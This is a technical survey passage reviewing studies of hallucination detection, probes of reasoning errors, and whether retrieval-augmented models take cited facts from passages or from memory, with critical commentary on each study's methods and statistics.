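Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, directly measured how much order helps. The task was to flag each word that the source document didn't support in answers from RAGTruth, a collection drawn from six models. Itkin described every word with 33 features. Twenty come from the text, such as whether the word appears in the source and its position in the answer. Seven come from a model that predicts whether the source supports a sentence, and six come from the probabilities that TinyLlama, a small outside model, assigns to the words. None of the features measures the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer.

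The best classifier was a bidirectional recurrent network, which processes the words in sequence from both ends and keeps a running summary. Itkin compared it with the same network trained and tested on answers with their words in random order, and with two classifiers that process one word at a time.

| Classifier | What it adds | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one word at a time | | 0.730 |
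| Nonlinear network, one word at a time | More flexible use of the features | 0.765 |
| Recurrent network, shuffled words | Access to the other words | 0.791 |
| Recurrent network, original order | Order | 0.840 |

Order contributed 0.049 of the total gain of 0.110, which is the largest single share but less than half. Someone who compared only the first and last rows could have credited the whole gain to order.

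Even the 0.049 could arise without a signal that changes in an informative way, because the labels come in runs. The next word is unsupported 90.2% of the time after an unsupported word, but only 0.6% of the time after a supported one. If a model invents the phrase "in the spring of 1987", the words "the" and "of" look harmless by themselves, but a network that sees the words in order can use the evidence at "1987" to identify the words beside it as unsupported too.

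The network also took the finished answer as input. A version that processed the words only forwards scored 0.802, just 0.011 above the network given all the words in random order. A version that processed them only backwards scored 0.817. Even the forward version used features unavailable during generation, such as a word's position relative to the end of the answer. Most of the gain from keeping the words in order in this experiment therefore depended on using later words.

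Itkin then ran the detectors on hidden states from two of the models that wrote the answers, taking four layers per word:

| Input and classifier | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, linear probe | 0.543 | 0.574 |
| Hidden states, recurrent network | 0.637 | 0.631 |
| 33 outside features, recurrent network | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| Both inputs, recurrent network | 0.748 | 0.793 |

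The recurrent network beat the linear probe by 0.094 and 0.057. This comparison did not include a shuffled version, and the network is also nonlinear and has access to other words, so the gain could again have several causes.

Itkin concludes from the low scores that a model doesn't "know" when it is hallucinating, but the network probably overfit, with 16,384 numbers per word and only about 2,500 training answers per model. As the last row shows, adding hidden states to the 33 features made the detector worse, although a perfectly trained detector would ignore useless inputs. The choice of layers doesn't seem to be the problem. In a smaller test on all 32 layers of the Llama model, the best layer scored only 0.527 with a linear probe and 0.590 with a recurrent network.

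Other probes have done far better on related tasks. Obeso and colleagues' probe scored only specific details, and Rathmayr and colleagues' probe scored each answer as a whole, on what appears to be the same set of test answers. Itkin's result is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to label every word than of what hidden states contain.

### Detecting when reasoning goes wrong and recovers

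A detector can score well on average and still flag errors at the wrong time. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect when a model's reasoning goes wrong and when it recovers. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 gave every sentence two labels. The first marks whether the sentence introduces an error or an unsupported claim. The second marks whether the reasoning up to that point has gone wrong, and it can return to "correct" if the model repairs its mistake.

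The probe for the second label uses a weighted average of the hidden states in the current sentence, with the last token weighted about 2.7 times as much as the first. It also uses the score from a separate probe for the first label. The main comparison is with a probe that uses the unweighted average of all hidden states since the reasoning began.

| Model | All sentences: plain average | All sentences: current-sentence probe | Last sentence: plain average | Last sentence: current-sentence probe |
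|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.611 | 0.727 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.787 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.913 | 0.922 |

Over all sentences, the plain average had nearly the same AUC. To measure timing, Lu and colleagues used eight other scores, including how far the probe's reading jumps when an error begins, how many sentences pass before it crosses 0.5, and how long it stays above 0.5 after the reasoning recovers. Suppose the reasoning goes wrong at the fourth of six sentences. One probe reads 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, and another reads 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.45, 0.6, 0.8. Both have an AUC of 1, because every wrong state scores above every right one. But the second probe jumps by only 0.25 when the error begins and crosses 0.5 one sentence late.

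The researchers report that the plain average did much worse on these measures of onset and recovery, though they show the results only in a chart. This is to be expected, because a new error or correction can barely move an average over many sentences. If all sentences are the same length, the twentieth makes up only 5% of the average.

The result is weaker evidence for tracking how uncertainty changes during generation than it might seem. The plain average uses the whole record but ignores its order. The better probe uses the current sentence and, like the token-level probe of Obeso and colleagues, scores each step separately, so it is closer to repeated single readings than to a measure of how readings change. Its training also gives extra weight to the last sentence, which may explain part of its advantage on that sentence.

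The labels also have a weakness, because they measure error in hindsight rather than how unsure the model was at the time. Claude knew whether the final answer was right, and the researchers required the last label to agree with that. When the answer was wrong, Claude had to find where the reasoning went wrong. Human reviewers agreed with more than 96% of the labels in a sample, but a label made this way can mark a sentence as the turning point even if the model's state didn't change there.

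Position in the text can also raise the score over all sentences. Errors were rarer early on, so a probe could beat chance just by detecting how far the reasoning had progressed. This would fit Llama's drop from 0.873 over all sentences to 0.727 on the last one, where position gives no clue. It can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepSeek model's score rose.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

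To test whether order matters, two detectors should get the same readings from the same stretch of text, with the same labels and type of classifier. One should get the readings in order, and the other should get them shuffled, without any position numbers or running averages that would reveal the order. Itkin's experiment comes closest, but its shuffled words kept both the position numbers and the running averages, which may have made order look less valuable than it is.

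Length needs a separate control because other features can depend on it. If entropy falls from 2 to 0 over 200 tokens, the slope is −0.01 per token. The same fall over 400 tokens has a slope of −0.005. A classifier could use these slopes to tell long texts from short ones, even though entropy fell by the same amount in both. Researchers can check for this by training a baseline on length and position alone.

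To support a claim about early warning, a test should give the detector a fixed number of tokens and exclude texts that have already stated their answer. Three of the six series in *Tracing Uncertainty* would not meet these requirements, since they measure the probability of a final answer that the model has yet to write. On GSM8K, leaving them out lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.727–0.807 with all six series to 0.722–0.787 with the next-token series alone.

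There is good evidence so far that many readings predict errors better than one. Only one of these studies isolates the effect of the readings' order. Order improved prediction modestly in that study, but the readings didn't come from the model that wrote the text. It is still unknown whether the order of a model's own uncertainty readings improves prediction.

### The final answer or the next option

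A record of readings may also follow something other than uncertainty. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examines probes that predict a model's final answer while it is still reasoning. Such a probe may succeed by reading the option that is about to appear, although researchers often take its success as a sign that the model has already decided. A model that weighs several options writes their names, and just before each name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce it.

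The two explanations make the same prediction just before the model names its final answer, so Han and colleagues looked at moments when it was about to name a wrong option. Suppose the options are Ana, Ben and Cara, the answer is Cara, and the model is about to write "Ben breaks the second rule". The probe should return Ben if it reads the next name and Cara if it reads a settled decision.

They used a synthetic reasoning task in which nothing on the surface identifies the answer. For each text, they took the hidden state at the token before the first wrong option, provided that the model had not yet named the right one. They then trained one probe to predict the next option named and another to predict the final answer, both from the same states. Each probe gives option $k$ the score

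$$s_k = (Ux) \cdot (Va_k)$$

where $x$ is the hidden state after centring and rescaling, $a_k$ is a vector for the option, and the trained matrices $U$ and $V$ reduce each of them to four numbers. The option with the highest score is the prediction.

Chance accuracy differs slightly between the two targets. With five options, a random guess at the final answer is right 20% of the time. The next option named is always a wrong answer in this setup, so a probe that learned only to exclude the right answer would predict the next option correctly 25% of the time.

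| Model and task | Next option: accuracy | Next option: chance | Final answer: accuracy | Final answer: chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, synthetic task | 0.966 | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, synthetic task | 0.867 | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, public logic puzzles | 0.705 | 0.211 | 0.166 | 0.173 |

The probes easily detected the next option but could barely detect the final answer. The readings in the table come from the last layer, which mainly serves to predict the next token, but Qwen showed the same pattern at layers 20, 24 and 28 on the synthetic task. The public puzzles are weaker evidence because some of the probed positions come after the model has named the right answer.

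The states may still contain some information about the final answer. In the first two rows, accuracy is slightly above chance, though below the threshold the researchers set in advance. They also added an artificial signal for the final answer to the states, and the probe detected it at a tenth of its full strength. But a natural signal might take another form, which the probe could miss. All the results come from texts with a correct final answer, and the first two rows include only texts that named a wrong option first.

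The effect can make a record of readings look like a gradual decision. In Qwen's texts, a probe for the final answer had an accuracy of 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. Two tokens after the answer, accuracy had fallen to 0.389. This quick drop suggests that the probe was picking up a signal for the next word, since a settled decision should last longer.

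The rise also doesn't mean that the outcome became more certain. Qwen solved 98.7% of these problems, so its outcome distribution was presumably almost settled from the start. On problems where the outcome is less certain, the same kind of probe could switch from Ben to Cara to Ana as the text discusses each one, and the record would look as if the model's likely answer kept changing.

Uncertainty measures can respond to surface features of the text in a similar way. In an example from *Tracing Uncertainty*, Qwen-3 had to work out how much more likely one result with a die was than another. It used the ratio instead of the difference and answered 200% instead of 25%. At the token where it made this choice, the signal rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding text. But there were many earlier peaks, and the largest came at the opening of the text and at the heading "Final Answer".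 The researchers attribute those two to formatting. Someone who didn't already know where the error was could not have found it from the height of the peaks.

Han and colleagues found the opposite in another test, in which Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about general-knowledge questions. A probe that could draw on the whole reasoning text decoded the final answer much more easily than the next option. A follow-up with Qwen3.5-4B gave a similar result. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from the main experiment, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. One possibility is that a model often has the answer to a general-knowledge question before it starts to reason, but has to work out the answer to the synthetic task. The researchers tried to run a matched comparison, but the probe for the next option didn't train reliably.

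An experiment could test whether changes in a probe's reading track uncertainty by keeping the next name the same. It would compare readings taken just before that name in texts with different outcome distributions, and check whether the readings vary with the distributions. A probe that only detects which name comes next would give the same reading each time.

Han and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by altering its hidden states, which could have shown whether a decision was already in place. Their interventions failed the checks meant to show that the method worked, so a failure to change the answer doesn't mean that no decision existed. The researchers draw no causal conclusion either way.

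## Telling whether a cited fact came from the passage or from memory

A model can be as confident in a fact it remembers from training as in one it has read in the prompt. The source of a fact matters in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt, and the model cites them in its answer. Someone who sees "[2]" after a date will assume the date came from passage 2. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often a cited value came from the model's memory instead, and tested whether the model's output probabilities can reveal when this happens.

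### Correct citations that the model didn't use

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the passage supports the statement, and as faithful if the passage also helped cause the model to make it. If passage 1 gives Berlin as the capital of Germany, the citation in "Berlin [1]" is correct, but it is faithful only if the model used the passage to produce the answer. The paper uses the term "post-rationalisation" for cases where the model recalls the answer and then looks for a passage that agrees.

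They looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. After the model answered a question, they copied a short phrase from its answer into a different passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. The citation moved this way for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set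 based on other web pages. The added words must have caused the change, because the model always chose its most probable token and would have repeated its original citation without them.

A few matching words can therefore lead the model to cite a passage. But these experiments don't show where the answer came from. Ledger's name may have come from the right article even though the model cited the wrong passage.

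### Replacing a value and asking again

To find the source of the answer itself, Abbas and colleagues used counterfactual value substitution, a method they adapted from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). They found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false value, and had the model answer again.

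In one example, the question is who plays Snowman in the 1977 film *Smokey and the Bandit*. The researchers changed 1977 to 1952 in every passage. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the date as 1977 and cited three passages, so the date must have come from memory. In another example, they changed the release year of the first iPhone to 1967. The model wrote that the phone came out on June 29, 1967, which shows that the model took the year from the passages.

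An answer with the original value counts as coming from memory, and one with the false value as coming from the context. The researchers usually discard answers that contain both values or neither, and they leave out any question that mentions the value itself. The rate of answers from memory is then

$$\text{rate} = \frac{n_{\text{original}}}{n_{\text{original}} + n_{\text{false}}}$$

which is the same formula as Longpre and colleagues' "memorization ratio". The main test used 800 factual questions from a dataset called ASQA, with five passages for each.

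| Model | From memory | Labelled answers | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 | 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 | 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 | 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 | 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of answers from memory included a citation, about the same share as for answers from the context. The presence of a citation is therefore not evidence that the model used a passage.

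The rate rises with size in the Qwen models, as it did in the older models that Longpre and colleagues tested. A model can only repeat the original value if it has learned it, and larger models have learned more, so the rise doesn't have to mean that they rely less on passages. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises a similar problem with the memorization ratio, which can't identify cases where the model never learned the original answer.

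Results from newer models also make it risky to extend the trend, because the way an experiment presents the conflict between passage and memory can matter more than which model it tests. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a single false sentence in front of each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it 97.6% to 99.1% of the time. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5.

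### What the rate depends on

The rates in the table come from moving each date by 18 to 40 years. Abbas and colleagues also tried smaller and larger changes on two of the models:

| Change in the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, found the same pattern in earlier models. They asked GPT-4o when a congressman became chairman of a committee, and without a document it answered 1975. It switched to 1965 when an edited document gave that year, but stayed with 1975 when the document gave 1899.

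The measured rate therefore depends partly on how implausible the false value is. A model might normally read a film's date from the passage, but fall back on memory when the passage gives the date as 1827. The test would then label the answer as coming from memory, even though the original answer came from the passage. Abbas and colleagues accept this, and describe what they measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. The smallest change best approximates a test of where an answer came from, so 4.6% and 8.5% are better estimates than the headline figures. Even these figures describe what a model does when the passage and its memory disagree. In ordinary use, the two mostly agree, and both may contribute to the answer.

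For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate also rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four. The number of passages made no clear difference, with a rate of 9.1% for one passage and 7.7% for ten.

An error in the first version of the experiment had a larger effect. The researchers had edited the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have a text that placed the games in 2029. A model that answered "2016" might have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory. Human judges disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them for this reason. Editing the titles and dropping questions that contained the original value lowered the rate of answers counted as memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Other substitution experiments may have inflated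 rates if they left a copy of the original value in the prompt.

Some answers don't fit either label because the model evidently used both sources. In 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, Qwen2.5-14B reported both the false value and the one it remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong. The researchers count these answers as coming from the context. If they had left them out, the model's rate would have been 20.0% instead of 13.3%. Three annotators judged 120 of this model's answers, and their majority vote matched the automatic label 82.8% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned such objections.

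### Cheaper ways to detect an answer from memory

Substitution requires a second answer for every value being checked. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods that need less computation, using the substitution results as labels. The scores below are averages over the six models.

| Type of method | What it measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
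| Deletion | How much the claim's probability depends on particular passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Contrast over the sentence | How much all the passages together change the sentence's probability | 0.67–0.70 |
| Contrast at the disputed token | How much all the passages together change the prediction of the value | 0.79 |

Entailment checking is the standard way to verify citations. It relies on the same kind of model that Kossen and colleagues used to compare answers. In ordinary use, it can't show where a claim came from, because a passage can support a claim that the language model wrote from memory.

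The argument is sound, but the AUROC of 0.51 adds little to it, because the checker was given the edited passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage that contained the value in the answer, whereas 96.5% of the cited answers from the context did. A simple search for the date in the cited passage would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checker missed the contradiction and on average rated the answers from memory as better supported (0.329 against 0.214). Three other checkers were no better. The failure in this test is therefore largely due to weak checkers, although Abbas and colleagues say otherwise.

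Deletion methods remove part of the context and measure how far the probability of the claim falls:

$$\Delta_i = \log p(\text{claim} \mid C) - \log p(\text{claim} \mid C \text{ without } d_i)$$

where $C$ is the full set of passages and $d_i$ is the passage removed. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this more efficiently by deleting random sets of sentences, computing the probability of the original answer each time, and fitting a linear model with one weight per sentence. In one example, 32 deletions were enough to score 98 sentences. If the model answered from memory, no sentence should get a large weight.

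Removing a passage may hardly lower the probability of an answer the model read from it, because the same fact may be available elsewhere. If two passages and the model's memory all give 1977, for example, the model can still produce "1977" after one passage is removed. A small drop therefore doesn't show that the answer came from memory. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite had an AUROC of 0.507 at telling the two apart, which is no better than guessing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed it to measure how much each source contributes to an answer, and this result doesn't mean that it fails at that.

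The remaining methods remove all the passages at once. Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, compare the perplexity of an answer with and without the context. A word's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, and they average it over the words of the answer, leaving out function words and words from the question. Their score simplifies to

$$\text{ConSens} = \frac{P_E - P_C}{P_E + P_C}$$

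where $P_E$ is the perplexity with an empty context and $P_C$ the perplexity with the passage. In their example, the answer describes David Baker as a biochemist and computational biologist. A passage about his work on proteins lowers the average perplexity from about 3,978 to 186, so the score is 0.91. A passage about a footballer of the same name makes the answer less likely, and the score is −0.94.

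ConSens had an AUROC of 0.92 in Vankov and colleagues' own test but averaged 0.70 in the comparison by Abbas and colleagues. The first test was easier because ChatGPT had written the answers from memory without seeing the passage, so they would often contain different details. In the later test, the model always had passages in its prompt.

Abbas and colleagues apply the same idea to the single token that carries the disputed value $v$:

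$$\Delta \log p = \log p(v \mid q, C) - \log p(v \mid q)$$

If a model gives "1977" a probability of 0.98 with the passages and 0.6 without them, the log-probability changes by only 0.49 nats, which suggests that the model didn't need the passages. For an obscure date with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.001, the change is 6.9 nats. A score for the whole sentence averages over about a dozen tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the date. The change in token entropy works in the same way, and Abbas and colleagues use it for their main detector. It was significantly better than their sentence-level score in three of the six models.

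### What the readings contain without the passages

The change in entropy combines two readings, one taken with the passages and one without. Only the reading without the passages is informative. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Entropy at the disputed token | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without passages | 0.607 | 0.833 | 0.818 | 0.778 | 0.736 | 0.683 |
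| With passages | 0.191 | 0.480 | 0.578 | 0.501 | 0.478 | 0.457 |
| Change between the two | 0.877 | 0.833 | 0.802 | 0.776 | 0.743 | 0.697 |

With the passages in the prompt, entropy was at chance in five of the six models. The exception was the smallest model, which gave only six answers from memory, too few for its scores to be reliable. The log-probability of the value followed the same pattern. This makes sense because a model that has just read a date will be nearly certain of it, whether or not it already knew the date. In the example above, both dates had a probability of 0.98 with the passages in the prompt.

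In the five larger models, entropy without the passages and the change in entropy both average 0.77, so also measuring entropy with the passages adds nothing. This is strong evidence that the detector measures what the model would have predicted from the question and the earlier part of its answer, since entropy computed without the passages can't depend on how the model used them.

Abbas and colleagues tested only output probabilities. Measures based on attention or hidden states might show a difference between reading and recalling that output probabilities don't. Some evidence suggests that the internal process of citing isn't closely tied to the answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) swapped activations in Llama-3.1-8B between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on whether a name in the question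 matched one in the document, and the state at the answer token was not among the most decisive.

### Knowing a fact and using it

To separate knowledge from use, Abbas and colleagues checked whether Qwen2.5-7B could produce each original value without any passages.

| Could the model give the value without passages? | Kept the original value | Followed the edited passage | From memory | AUROC within the group |
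|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (220 claims) | 29 | 191 | 13.2% | 0.651 |
| No (205 claims) | 6 | 199 | 2.9% | 0.812 |

The model was more than four times as likely to answer from memory when it already knew the value, but it still followed the edited passage for 191 of the 220 values it knew.

A crude detector could flag every claim whose value the model can produce without the passages. It would catch 29 of the 35 answers from memory (83%), but it would also flag 191 of the 390 answers from the context (49%). Its AUROC would be about 0.67, although it measures nothing about the passages. The change in entropy has an AUROC of 0.776 on the same model, so well over half of its advantage over guessing could come from whether the model already knows the value.

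The hardest comparison is among the 220 claims that were already in the model's memory. A signal that the model used the passage should separate the 29 cases where it kept to its memory from the 191 where it didn't, but the AUROC for this comparison falls to 0.651. Even this may partly reflect how strongly each fact was held in memory. Wu and colleagues found that the higher the probability a model assigned to its own answer, the less often it adopted the document's answer.

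The detector scores higher on values the model couldn't produce, possibly because the model partly knows some of them. A model may give the right year a probability of 0.2 and still name another year, and the detector can distinguish this partial knowledge from complete ignorance. But the figure of 0.812 rests on only six answers from memory. By a common approximation, the standard errors are about 0.11 for the 0.812 and 0.06 for the 0.651, so the gap could be due to chance. The readings without passages are better evidence that the signal mainly tracks knowledge.

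A detector based on the change in entropy is least useful in the most common situation, where the passage agrees with what the model learned in training. If a passage gives the capital of France as Paris, entropy will barely change whether the model took the answer from the passage or from memory.

### When a warning is worth giving

A program could use the detector to mark suspicious citations for the reader. Suppose that an unnecessary warning costs 1 and a missed answer from memory costs $c$. If a share $p$ of the marked claims really came from memory, each warning saves $pc$ on average and costs $1 - p$. Warnings are worthwhile if $pc > 1 - p$, which means

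$$p > \frac{1}{1 + c}$$

The share $p$ is the detector's precision, and $1/(1+c)$ is its break-even value. If both errors are equally harmful, the precision must be above 0.5. The highest precision Abbas and colleagues found was 0.45, for Qwen2.5-14B, so warnings would do more harm than good.

The main obstacle is that claims from memory are rare. Suppose a detector catches half of them and wrongly flags 10% of all other claims. If 82 of 1,000 claims came from memory, as the rate for Qwen2.5-7B implies, the detector flags 41 of these and about 92 others, for a precision of 0.31. If 200 of the 1,000 came from memory, the same detector has a precision of 0.56.

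The verdict also depends on treating missed answers from memory and unnecessary warnings as equally bad. At a precision of 0.45, warnings become worthwhile once a missed answer is about 1.2 times as bad as an unnecessary warning. That ratio is easy to reach, since an unnecessary warning only makes the reader check a sound citation. When a missed answer counted three times as much as an unnecessary warning, the detector lowered the weighted error total by 32.1% for Qwen2.5-14B. The reduction was 7.4% or less for the other five models, with no reduction for three of them.

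A real system would also have to find the doubtful value itself, whereas in the experiments the researchers knew which value to score. When they scored every number in the answer and took the most suspicious one, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668. (The 0.760 is slightly lower than the earlier figure because they scored the value within the whole answer.) Answers had 3.8 candidate numbers on average, and the detector picked the right one about half the time.

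It is unclear how well these results carry over to other models and other kinds of text. The method needs token probabilities, which closed models often don't provide, and the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. It also needs a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of the ASQA answers contained one, compared with only 16.5% of answers in a set of long explanations and 21.8% in a set of list answers. The last two sets together produced just seven answers from memory, too few to test a detector. The test could cover more facts, since Longpre and colleagues replaced names of people and places as well as dates and numbers, but an explanation often has no single value to replace.

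## The internal signal for relying on context

When the passages were in the prompt, Abbas and colleagues could not tell from the output probabilities they tested whether the model had read an answer in the text or recalled it from training. Other researchers have looked for the difference inside the network, by training probes on hidden states and by changing hidden states or single components to see whether the model switches between using the passage and using its memory.

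### Probes for the source of an answer

To train a probe for context reliance, researchers need answers whose source they know. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) used prompts that contradict what the model learned in training, so the answer reveals which source the model followed. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that such prompts conflate where an answer came from with how the model resolves a contradiction. Their dataset, AttriWiki, gives the model only one source at a time.

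For each Wikipedia passage, the researchers chose a name and tested whether the model could produce it without the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in and removed a different one, so the model had to read it. Each prompt ended with a cue for the name, such as "The river is called".

The scores here are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets about 0.5. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a linear probe on a weighted average of all layers scored 0.912 to 0.922 at the first token of the answer and 0.935 to 0.958 at the last token of the name. Classifiers that used only the words of the passage scored 0.648 to 0.675.

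Probes can clearly decode the signal, but it may be simpler than a record of where the answer came from. The prompt contains every name that the model had to read and none that it had to recall, so searching the prompt for the model's answer would separate the two groups almost perfectly. (The text classifiers couldn't do this because they didn't have the answer.) A probe might detect only that a name has occurred before, or that the model knows the name well. Brink and colleagues report that their probes also work on the contradictory prompts from the 2024 study, but there too, only answers from the context repeat a word in the prompt. AttriWiki leaves out passages that state a fact the model already knows, where searching the prompt couldn't show whether the model read the answer or recalled it.

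### Comparing hidden states with and without the passage

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, are concerned with this case, where the text looks the same whichever source the model used. They run the model with and without the passage and measure how the hidden state at the last token moves. They call the measure Latent Trajectory Shift:

$$\text{LTS}_\ell = (h_\ell^{c} - h_\ell^{0}) \cdot v_\ell$$

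Here $h_\ell^{c}$ and $h_\ell^{0}$ are the states at layer $\ell$ with and without the passage, and $v_\ell$ is the direction along which the difference between them varies most over a sample of passages. If the state moves from $(1, 2)$ to $(4, 6)$, the difference is $(3, 4)$. The shift is 5 if $v_\ell$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$, but 0 if it is $(0.8, -0.6)$, because the measure only registers movement along $v_\ell$. Despite its name, the measure follows the state across layers at one token, not across the text as the model generates it.

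Yu and colleagues used a logistic regression to distinguish passages that were in the model's training data from passages that weren't. It combined the shifts from 10 to 23 layers with some features of the output. They used 250 Wikipedia passages, half from before March 2017 and half from after February 2018. The AUC ranged from 0.708 to 0.951 across nine models. Output features from the same two runs averaged only 0.579 by themselves, so nearly all of the signal came from the hidden states. A version that used the labels to choose $v_\ell$ reached 0.969 to 0.981 in three models, but they used 100 of the 250 passages both to choose the direction and to test it, which probably inflated the score.

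Yu and colleagues state that their method doesn't verify where any individual answer came from. If a passage was in the training data, the model can possibly answer from memory, but it can also read the answer from the passage. A new passage can also resemble something the model remembers.

Whether the method detects membership is also uncertain. The nine models date from 2024, so their training data could easily include Wikipedia articles from after February 2018, and the classifier may be distinguishing older articles from newer ones. Matching the two groups by topic changed the AUC by less than 0.06 in three models, but matching by topic doesn't remove the difference in date. On MIMIR, a test that takes both groups from the Wikipedia part of a public training collection, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference in origin between MIMIR's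 two groups, but such a difference should make the groups easier to tell apart. A method that relied on dates would show the same drop if MIMIR's groups are of similar age.

They also added random noise to blocks of layers. The AUC fell by 0.408 when the noise was in layers 4 to 8 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and by 0.021 when it was in the last layers of Llama-3.1-8B. These drops help locate the signal. They call this causal evidence, but it doesn't show that the model uses the signal, because they measured the detector's score and not the model's choice between passage and memory.

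### A direction that switches the answer

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) provides much stronger evidence of control. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that share a false statement and a question and differ only in an instruction. If the statement is that the capital of France is London, a model should answer "London" when told to use only the context and "Paris" when told to ignore it. They scored models by pair accuracy, the share of pairs with both answers right. A model that always followed the context would score 0, and one that answered correctly under each instruction 90% of the time, independently, would score 81%.

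They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task, then copied the attention outputs at the last prompt token from one run of a pair into the other. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The answer from the context became likely only after layer 24, so the model seems to choose which source to use before it retrieves the answer.

Minder and colleagues then searched for a single direction $u$, of length 1, that carries this choice in the hidden state after layer 16. They took the states $h_s$ and $h_t$ from the two runs of a pair and replaced only the part of $h_t$ that lies along $u$:

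$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + (u \cdot h_s - u \cdot h_t)\,u$$

They left the model unchanged and adjusted $u$ so that the altered run gave the other run's answer as reliably as possible. After finding $u$, they no longer needed a second run. They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the state's value along $u$ to 6 to steer the model toward the context, or to −6 to steer it toward memory. For example, if $u$ is $(1, 0)$, a state of $(4, 3)$ becomes $(6, 3)$ or $(-6, 3)$.

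Setting this one value gave the fine-tuned model a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for written instructions. In the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no training on the task, the same direction gave a pair accuracy of 73%, well above what the model achieved with written instructions. In the base model, which has no training in following instructions, pair accuracy was 0% without examples. With ten worked examples in the prompt, setting the value worked better than written instructions. Minder and colleagues found directions with a similar effect in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

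The method gave less control when the model had to use the context in a calculation than when it could copy the answer directly, a weakness that matters for longer answers. For example, the model might be given 5 + 1 = 8 and asked for (5 + 1)/2, so the answer according to the context is 4.

### Instructed and spontaneous choice

There is some evidence that the same direction might govern the model's choices in ordinary use, when nobody tells it which source to prefer. The direction works in models that Minder and colleagues did not fine-tune, so the training didn't create it. They also compared versions of Llama and found that those better at the task had more widely separated values along $u$ for the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908. Capable versions therefore seem to set this value themselves when an instruction tells them which source to prefer.

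But the paired prompts differed only in their instructions, so the search was bound to find a direction that carries an instruction. A model could choose spontaneously by other means. Suppose its later layers follow the context whenever

$$x + c > m$$

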